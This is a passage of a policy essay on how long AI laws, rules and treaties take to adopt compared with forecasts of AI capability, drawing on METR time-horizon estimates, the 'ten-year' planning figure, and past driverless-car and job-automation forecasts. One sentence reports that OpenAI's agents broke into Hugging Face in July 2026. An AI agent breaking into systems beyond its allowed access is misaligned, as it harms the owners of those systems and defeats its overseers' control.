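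Rulemaking can take longer than legislation. In December 2020, investigators disclosed that hackers had broken into government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. Congress responded 15 months later, in March 2022, with a law known as CIRCIA that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The law gave the cybersecurity agency CISA two years to propose detailed rules and another 18 months to finish them. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

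A president can act faster by using powers that Congress has already granted. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. But Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

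Officials can sometimes start work before the rules exist. Lehane wrote in July 2026 that the government was already testing the cyber abilities of new models while still working on the framework for such tests, which it hoped to have in place by early August. He also complained that companies needed a more consistent process.

### Treaties and verification

Treaties have an extra stage, because countries usually have to ratify them after signing. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its founding statute came into force in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. Countries can move faster if they leave out inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, less than three years after it opened for signature, but it still has no inspectorate.

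One treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries negotiated it in about two years and adopted it in May 2024. It is a poor guide to how long a treaty restricting AI development would take, because it sets broad principles and doesn't provide for inspections of data centres.

Inspecting AI development is also technically difficult. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether a company is training a harmless language model there or a system with military uses. One proposed solution is to build monitoring into AI chips, but the Centre doesn't estimate how long that would take. Engineers would have to design the mechanism, rival states would have to confirm that it had no back doors, and manufacturers would have to put it into new chips while older ones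 stayed in use. Governments could fund the first two steps before agreeing on a treaty. Waiting for the treaty would add the engineering time to the negotiating time.

### The durations compared

| Policy | Period counted | Duration | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting requirement | Order signed to deadline for starting it | 3 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU postponement | Proposal to entry into force | 8 months | In force |
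| California's SB 53 | Introduction to entry into force | 12 months | In force |
| CIRCIA | Disclosure of the attack to passage | 15 months | Law in force; agency missed its 2025 deadline for the rules |
| Illinois' audits | Senate vote to application | 19 months | Due in January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction to entry into force | 22 months | Due in January 2027 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Proposal to entry into force | 3 years 7 months | Operating |
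| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signature to entry into force | 4 years 3 months | In force |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal to enforcement | 5 years 3 months | Enforceable |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal to application | 6 years 7 months | Due in December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems in products | Proposal to application | 7 years 3 months | Due in August 2028 |

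A deadline can depend as much on the choice of policy as on the forecast of AI progress. Suppose a government wants a law in effect by January 2030. If the law takes as long as the EU's duties for stand-alone systems, the government should have proposed it in June 2023. If it takes only as long as SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, legislators can introduce it in January 2029.

The table also includes only policies that were adopted, so a planner who relies on its lead times alone will start too late. SB 1047 and many other bills never became law. If a bill had a one in three chance of passing each year, its sponsors would need three attempts on average, and there would be about a 30 per cent chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) that they still had no law after three years.

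### Preparing before a crisis

The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that Congress often passes sweeping laws quickly after a crisis, but takes their content almost entirely from existing proposals. The post gives three examples:

- After the financial crash of 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, largely on the basis of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier.
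- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, older surveillance proposals became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.
- CIRCIA drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds attack became public.

On this view, it is too late to start drafting when a political opening arrives. People who want AI rules should already have short, technically sound proposals ready, and should already be known and trusted by legislators' staff. The post adds that industry is well ahead on this, with more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

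Because the examples are all successes, they don't show how often preparation works. Senator Kennedy, for example, had his shutdown bill ready in September 2026 and still could not rush it through the Senate. The examples also don't show whether preparation would work for outside campaigners, since, as gabsherm concedes, the proposals all came from people inside government. But the argument is plausible because a crisis shortens passage much more than drafting, so having a finished draft removes the step that would otherwise cause delay.

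Others argue that haste produces poor rules, and they often cite the PATRIOT Act. The government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. The EU's quick postponement has drawn similar criticism. Niestadt reports that the Commission held only brief consultations and carried out no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. Some of those it consulted disagreed that the changes were technical.

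Preparation partly answers this objection because it lets people examine a proposal before the crisis. But a prepared proposal can go out of date. The Commission spent more than a year turning its White Paper into a draft law, and the result was still a poor fit for GPT-3. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the AI Act may be premature and could commit Europe to rules that don't match how AI develops. One remedy is to give officials broad powers. Within weeks of the 2008 rescue, the Treasury dropped its plan to buy banks' bad assets and bought shares in the banks instead, which the law allowed. Broad powers, however, leave legislators with less say in how officials act.

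For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act sets the main duties, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft the code. It came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, but the Commission can update it without a new law.

Governments can also do much of the standards and staffing work early, whatever the final rules are. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office already had more than 125 employees before its enforcement powers began. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the EU's experience since then supports its conclusion.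 Hiring and training inspectors early would shorten the part of the process that delayed the AI Act most recently.

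## Why do so many plans assume about ten years?

If governments had ten years, even the slowest duties in the EU's AI Act, which take seven years and three months from proposal to application, would take effect in time. Ten years is also a common figure. OpenAI's leaders used it in 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it in 2025, and policy writers plan for "the next decade". But they applied it to different events and said little about how they worked it out.

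### Where the figure comes from

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They gave no probability or calculation. Something that could happen within ten years could also happen in three, so their statement was a reason to start early. Yet *Superintelligence*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, carried the subtitle "OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare", which presented the possibility as a guaranteed ten years. OpenAI's ten years end in May 2033, and by December 2026 only about six and a half were left.

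Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, instead used "a decade" to mean the time until one could hire an AI agent like an employee or an intern. He explained this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In October 2025, he thought agents couldn't do such a job because they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer, and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy cited an intuition from about fifteen years of watching other people's predictions and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI was at least a decade away, which turned his middle guess into a minimum.

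Within three months Karpathy had changed how he worked. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 per cent to agents in December. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports a later post in which he wrote that a few people have agents that finish in weeks what would have taken experienced professionals years, while most professionals see only a modest benefit. He could believe all this and still expect a complete AI employee to take until 2035. But because his ten-year estimate came from intuition, nobody else can work out how much of the progress he expected in that time has already happened.

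Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, uses the next ten years as a period to think about in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, where he sketches how the economy and politics might develop. At some point in that time, he expects AI to become able to act purposefully over long periods, learn from experience, or both, which the language models of 2025 could not do. He guesses that the first such systems will arrive between 2029 and 2035, but would not be very surprised if they came much sooner. By that estimate, a legislator who read the essay as advice to prepare for 2035 could be six years late.

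Sometimes the horizon is just a report's topic. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in 2016, looked fourteen years ahead at a typical North American city. The organisers chose 2030 as a theme and did not predict that anything decisive would happen that year.

Ten years also used to sound alarming. Helen Toner describes the change in an essay excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because the preparations could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance by 2036 was above 10 per cent. Now many people who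 say "ten or twenty years" argue that there is no rush. A commenter under the excerpt adds that this shift has happened mainly in technology circles, and that a room of computational physicists laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon take their jobs.

Habit may partly explain the appeal of ten years, though there is little direct evidence for this. The US Congressional Budget Office makes ten-year projections, and the British government called its 2021 AI strategy a ten-year plan. A ten-year forecast is convenient for officials writing such plans. Ten is also a round number, so someone with only a rough idea of the timing is more likely to say ten than eleven. Earlier forecasters of human-level AI favoured dates 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

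### What has to be true for the window to last ten years

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a government expects AI to be able to do most office jobs in six years, which is close to Metaculus's date for the first general AI system. It expects firms to take another four years to adopt the technology widely, so mass unemployment would begin in 2037. Its policy takes five years to put in place, which means that work has to start by 2032. This plan depends on six assumptions:

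- The government can treat the median arrival date as its deadline.
- AI keeps improving at the pace the forecasters expected.
- Several years pass between arrival and harm.
- The government knows how long its policy will take.
- AI becomes able to do all the jobs at about the same time.
- Less capable systems do no serious harm before then.

The following table changes one assumption at a time. The numbers are only illustrative.

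| What changes | Years until the harm | Years left to start work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 |
| The government prepares for a 20% chance that the capability arrives in 2 years | 6 | 1 |
| AI improves twice as fast | 7 | 2 |
| AI improves half as fast | 16 | 11 |
| Criminals misuse a copy 6 months after arrival | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Firms take 15 years to adopt the technology | 21 | 16 |
| The policy takes 7 years | 10 | 3 |
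| The policy takes 1 year | 10 | 9 |
| AI can do programmers' jobs in 2 years and the rest in 6 | 6 for programmers | 1 |
| A weaker system does serious harm in 1 year | 1 | None: work had to start 4 years ago |

The window could be longer than ten years, since slow adoption alone would double it. But several assumptions could also fail at once and shorten it. If the capability arrived in two years and criminals had a copy six months later, the government would have two and a half years for a policy that takes five.

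Some evidence suggests that progress is not steady. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. The true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3, which would shorten the six years in the example to between two and about four and a half. Some forecasters had already allowed for a speed-up, so this correction does not apply to their forecasts.

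METR's estimate is hard to check because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate covers only one company, and METR thinks progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Even so, a forecaster who assumes constant progress should now have to justify that assumption.

The assumption about weaker systems affects the result most, and events have already contradicted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when few people would have said that AGI existed. Governments never had ten years to make rules on how companies test such agents.

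### A test using METR's time horizons

A simple calculation shows how much a decade demands. In March 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. The number of doublings needed to get from 16 hours to a longer task is:

> doublings = log₂(task length ÷ 16 hours)

Reaching a month takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4, doublings, and reaching a year takes log₂(125), or about 7. The waiting time depends on how long each doubling takes. Four months is a reasonable fast value, and seven months is a reasonable slow one.

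| Task length | Doublings | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year | 7 | 28 months | 49 months |

Counting from March 2026, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in July 2028 at the faster pace and in April 2030 at the slower one. Reaching them would take ten years only if the horizon doubled every 17 months, which is less than half the slower pace.

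The starting point is uncertain because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In November 2026 it published new results using much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes 2.1 doublings, or about 7 months, and reaching year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. That puts year-long tasks in the summer of 2028, almost the same date as the older figures gave. METR's researchers are still cautious about their measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving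 rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

Most employers would also want a success rate above 50 per cent. If a model's horizon at 80 per cent success were a fifth as long as its horizon at 50 per cent, reaching the same task length at 80 per cent would take another 2.3 doublings. That adds nine months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower one, so the total is still far less than a decade.

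Some forecasters now think AI needs a shorter horizon than they once thought. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80 per cent horizon of three years. He reduced that to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is partly why his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

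### What could still make it a decade

Someone who accepts these figures can still defend the ten-year assumption by arguing that progress will slow down, that success on METR's tasks is weak evidence of how well AI would do real jobs, or that firms will take years to use what AI can do.

A slowdown is possible, but there was little sign of one in late 2026. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months,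 it usually took between six and eighteen.

The case against METR's tasks is stronger. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which helps with programming and mathematics. This training is much harder for tasks like choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

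In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart implies. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and that real work is messier.

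Four months is only about one doubling at the faster pace. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. But Naam's data come from actual jobs, which are closer to what a labour ministry needs to know about. If the data are representative, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will replace researchers. It remains a reasonable guide to when AI will be able to do long, well-specified programming tasks, which can include breaking into a computer system.

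The remaining argument for a ten-year window is that AI takes a long time to deploy, and it is a good argument for some policies. If AI can do year-long tasks in 2028 and deployment takes another seven years, the main effects on employment would come in 2035. But this reasoning only applies to harms that depend on wide adoption, and most of the sources that mention ten years don't make that distinction.

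Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI systems could complete multi-week software projects on their own. Two weeks of work is one doubling away from METR's November figure, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI systems would reach it in about March 2027, although only at a 50 per cent success rate.

### How a belief about time changes the advice

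An error in the assumed window affects which policies people recommend. RAND observed this in wargames it held in 2024, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. RAND ran the scenario six times, with players acting as senior officials advising the US president and a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

The players first received intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it called AGI and was asking the government for support. They had to judge whether to believe each claim. They also debated what was holding AI companies back and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation.

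Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

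The wargame players' other beliefs may explain part of the difference, because RAND did not assign a two-year timeline to half of them and a ten-year timeline to the other half. The result still suggests that officials who say "about ten years" should state what they expect by then. Two officials could agree on ten years but recommend opposite policies because one expects a better chatbot and the other expects a decisive military advantage.

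### The case for keeping a ten-year plan

Some valuable work pays off only after many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes founding a research field, completing a doctorate and rising to a senior post in government among his examples. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Someone who expected AI to transform the world within three years would have had little reason to start such a field.

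Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He sees about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so the book has about a four in five chance of coming out in time. His median date for the transformation is 2038, after a ten-year plan made today would end. Ord also worries that if people name an early year and it passes without a transformation, the public may dismiss all their warnings, including those that are still correct.

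Ball favors patience because he thinks early rules are hard to undo. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although he suspected that AI models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks. The bill would have written computing power thresholds into law, and he thought these were out of date before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Ball had said he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. OpenAI then released o1, which he thought could do this, and he later supported SB 53.

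A reader of Ball's essay replied that waiting also commits a country to a course. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so legislators who wait until they know which rules are sensible may no longer be able to pass them. This is a good argument against putting off all legislation, but it does not address Ball's point about rigid thresholds.

These arguments support spending ten years on some projects, but they don't show that ten years are available. A government could reasonably take ten years to train a generation of inspectors, reform its schools or develop chips that let rival states verify a treaty, and it would need to start now. It has no comparable reason to wait until the 2030s to regulate AI agents that can hack companies.

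## Did driverless cars and job automation arrive when policymakers were told to expect them?

In the mid-2010s, policymakers were told that driverless cars were about five years away and that computers might be able to do nearly half of American jobs within "a decade or two". These forecasts sounded as pressing as today's AI forecasts, came from people who knew the technology, and influenced policy. Most of the driverless-car dates have now passed, and the period for the jobs forecast is more than half over.

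### The driverless-car forecasts

In August 2016 Ford announced a "high-volume" driverless vehicle for ride-sharing in 2021. Electrek (2016) reprinted the press release, which specified SAE level 4, meaning a car that needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2017 General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019.

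The US transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, was just as hopeful. The blog post *US Secretary of Transportation* relays a 2015 interview in which he expected people to be using driverless cars everywhere in the world within ten years. In August 2016 he said "it could be five years, it could be less" before people could get into an autonomous car. BuzzFeed News gave that interview a much stronger headline, *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says*. Weeks later his department issued its Federal Automated Vehicle Policy, and an interviewer asked him how soon self-driving vehicles would make up a quarter of the cars on the road. He replied that he didn't know about percentages (GBH, 2016).

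Foxx was right about the first rides. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. But driverless cars had not gone mainstream by 2021. Ford closed Argo AI, its driverless-car joint venture with Volkswagen, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

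By late 2026 driverless taxis were a real business in a limited number of cities. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch). In September it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Driverless cars are also common in Beijing and Abu Dhabi (The Irish Times, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets*, 2026). But Europe had no fully driverless passenger service in October 2026 (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026), so Foxx was wrong to forecast driverless cars "everywhere".

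Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years, doubling roughly every seven months. An official who decided in 2021 that driverless cars were hype would have had to change her mind soon afterwards. But ride counts alone make the service look slightly better than it is. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites regulators' data showing that Waymo completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, and finds that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

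Growth could also slow. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* reports that Lyft's finance chief said that month that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale up, citing hardware, regulation, operating problems and a public backlash against AI. Lyft's president had expected ten years earlier that the change would take five years.

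### Britain's moving start date

The British government tried to prepare its laws for driverless cars by a stated date. In the November 2017 Budget, ministers said they wanted "fully self-driving cars" on the roads by 2021, with nobody on board to take over (UK government, *Building the new economy*, 2017). This aim made sense only if the technology would be ready by then. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, meant cars in use, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). RAND's *Driverless Cars* (2017) took the Budget to mean only that companies would be able to test such cars by 2021. The aim was ambiguous because "on the roads" can mean either.

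The date then moved several times:

| Statement | What ministers expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on the roads | By 2021 |
| August 2022 | Wide rollout of self-driving vehicles | By 2025 |
| May 2024 | Self-driving vehicles on the roads | As soon as 2026 |
| June 2025 | Small pilots of driverless taxis and buses | Spring 2026 |
| June 2025 | Possible wider rollout | From the second half of 2027 |

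The 2025 date comes from the UK government's *Self-driving revolution to boost economy and improve road safety* (2022), which also suggested that people might be able to buy cars that drove themselves on motorways within a year. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024) moved the date to 2026. By 2025, Auto Express reported, the department said it would put the legislation into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers brought the pilots forward to spring 2026 (UK government, 2025). The date for general use moved back by about six years in less than eight. The spring 2026 target looks closer to the original only because it was for pilots, which are much smaller than general use.

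The legal work began in 2018, when the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the law. The commissions published three consultation papers, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to the Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles*. They reported on 26 January 2022, after Hammond's target year for having the cars in use. Even if Ford had kept its promise, Britain would still have been working out which laws to change.

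The commissions recommended:

- a legal test to separate self-driving cars from cars that only assist a driver;
- a two-stage process for approving self-driving vehicles;
- monitoring of their safety after approval;
- no criminal responsibility for the way the car drives on the part of the person in the seat.

Parliament based the Automated Vehicles Act on this report, as the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament* (2024) explains. The Act became law in May 2024 and requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

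But it left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers that an Act gives them. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* lists what officials still had to create, including approval procedures, an independent team to investigate incidents, and protection against cyberattacks. In September 2026 the consultation on the wider rules was still to come, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety standard was still a draft awaiting Parliament's approval, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The marketing rules were finished. From 7 January 2027 it will be a crime to market a car as "driverless" or "self-driving" without government authorisation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026).

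If the Act takes full effect in late 2027, about nine years will have passed since the request for a review. That is longer than the planned wait for even the last duties in the EU's AI Act to take effect.

### Why London's robotaxis still have drivers

On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British start-up, began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars, with a licensed driver in the front seat. The Irish Times counted 15 cars. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12, on an app with 45,000 other drivers.

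Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, says the reason for the driver is legal. The companies used licences for private hire vehicles (minicabs), which require a driver. A permit scheme for trials without drivers had opened on 15 May, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage. The legal requirement does not explain why the companies chose private hire licences.

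An operator also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October the authority still had not said when it would publish its guidance on consent. Anonymous sources had told the *Financial Times* that the lack of guidance had caused the delay. Kersley, who interviewed current and former staff, also blames infighting at the authority, the limits of the technology and a power struggle in City Hall. If operators still don't apply for permits once the guidance is out, the technology or its cost was probably a large part of the problem. *The Irish Times* reports that analysts don't expect wider approval until 2027 or 2028.

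### Was the early lawmaking wasted?

Some legislation came too early to be useful. The first British law on driverless cars, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, settled how insurance would work when a car was driving itself. Insurers had helped to draft it, according to Insurance Times' *The government wants to see fully self-driving cars on the road*. It applied only to vehicles on an official list, and that list was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Acting early probably did little harm, since an insurance rule that covers no vehicles burdens hardly anyone.

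The larger review was useful. If the government had waited for Waymo's public launch in October 2020 and then taken the same nine years, the rules would not have been ready until about the end of 2029. The 2021 target was wrong about the technology, but it gave officials a reason to start early enough to be only slightly late. The industry body techUK says Britain spent almost a decade building one of the world's most comprehensive regimes for these vehicles. techUK's members took part in that work and some will profit from it, but the dates support the view that the time was not wasted.

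Starting later might also have made the process quicker, because more evidence would have been available. The London Assembly's committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived and who questioned the companies' safety claims. Nobody could have given that evidence in 2018. The committee also heard of cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and dealing badly with emergency services. An early law can still use such evidence if it leaves the details for later, as Britain's did, but leaving them for later is also one reason the process has taken so long.

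The government made less use of its time to prepare for job losses. Asked in 2017 about drivers who might lose their work, Hammond said that the country could not "hide from change" and that the government had to give people the skills they needed. Nine years later, the committee was still urging Transport for London to seek a fair transition, and money to pay for it, for London's more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers. London has not used the long warning to prepare, though it still has time, because a dozen or so cars with drivers in them have not displaced anyone.

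### The American bills of 2017

In September 2017 the US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design and performance of driverless cars. It would also have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet standards written for cars with human drivers, up from 2,500. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October. Several Democratic senators then blocked it because they thought its safety protections were too weak, and both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2019. Members later introduced new versions, but none had become law by the end of 2025.

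Driverless taxis spread anyway, under state rules. California began allowing tests without a driver in 2018, suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and took Waymo off its freeways in the same month as the construction-zone incident. The bill's higher limit on exemptions also mattered less than its supporters expected. It would have helped companies like Ford that wanted to sell cars without steering wheels, but Waymo built its service with cars that had them. Like the EU's first draft of the AI Act, the bill was written for a different form of the technology from the one that spread.

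Congress's failure to meet its own timetable did little harm, partly because the states could act instead. But companies faced different rules in different states, and there was no national safety standard written for cars without drivers.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The jobs forecast came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013) they estimated how many American jobs computers might be able to do:

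1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills involved in each.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They asked whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks if it had enough data, and chose only occupations they felt confident about.
3. They picked nine O*NET measures of things that computers find hard, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.
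4. They trained a classifier, a program that learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
5. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 70 per cent.

The headline figure is therefore:

> share at high risk = jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7 ÷ all jobs = 47%

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on the judgements of the people at the workshop, not on observed cases of automation. They then tested how well it predicted labels they had held back. A high score on that test shows that the labels were consistent with each other, but they could still have been wrong about what machines would do.

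Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", a timeframe that did not come from their model. They also said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Many people who quoted the study turned its rough estimate of capability and its guess about timing into a forecast that half of all workers would lose their jobs by the early 2030s.

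### How the OECD studies reached 9 and 14 per cent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. One bookkeeper may only enter figures, while another spends half the week advising clients. For *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they used a survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a probability of automation for each worker. Only 9 per cent of workers across 21 countries, and the same share in the United States, had a probability above 70 per cent.

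Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini reused the 70 hand-made labels in *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018), matching them with detailed survey data from Canada. They estimated that 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70 per cent. Another 32 per cent had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent, and they expected many of these jobs to change considerably.

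The 70 per cent cut-off explains some of the drop from 47 per cent. If an occupation has a 75 per cent probability of automation, Frey and Osborne would count everyone in it as at high risk. But if the individual workers' probabilities are spread evenly between 60 and 90 per cent, a third of the workers fall below the cut-off and are not counted, although the average is still 75 per cent.

All three figures also depend on the same 70 labels, directly or through Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so they differ mostly in how jobs were counted and hardly at all in what AI was assumed to be able to do. A minister who saw 9, 14 and 47 per cent might not have realised that the range left out the chance that the people at the workshop had misjudged which jobs machines would learn to do first.

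### What happened to the jobs

These are approximate figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for five large or much-discussed occupations on Frey and Osborne's list:

| Occupation | Probability of being automatable | Jobs in 2013 | Jobs in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 230,000 | 80,000 |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
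| Retail salespeople | 92% | 4.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

The Bureau changed some methods and definitions over these years, so small differences mean little. Five occupations are also too few to judge the whole ranking. *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, OECD, 2021) provides a broader check. Across 21 countries, employment in high-risk occupations still grew by about 6 per cent overall between 2012 and 2019, compared with about 18 per cent in low-risk ones. The ranking therefore had some predictive value, although other causes, such as trade and online shopping, may explain part of the difference.

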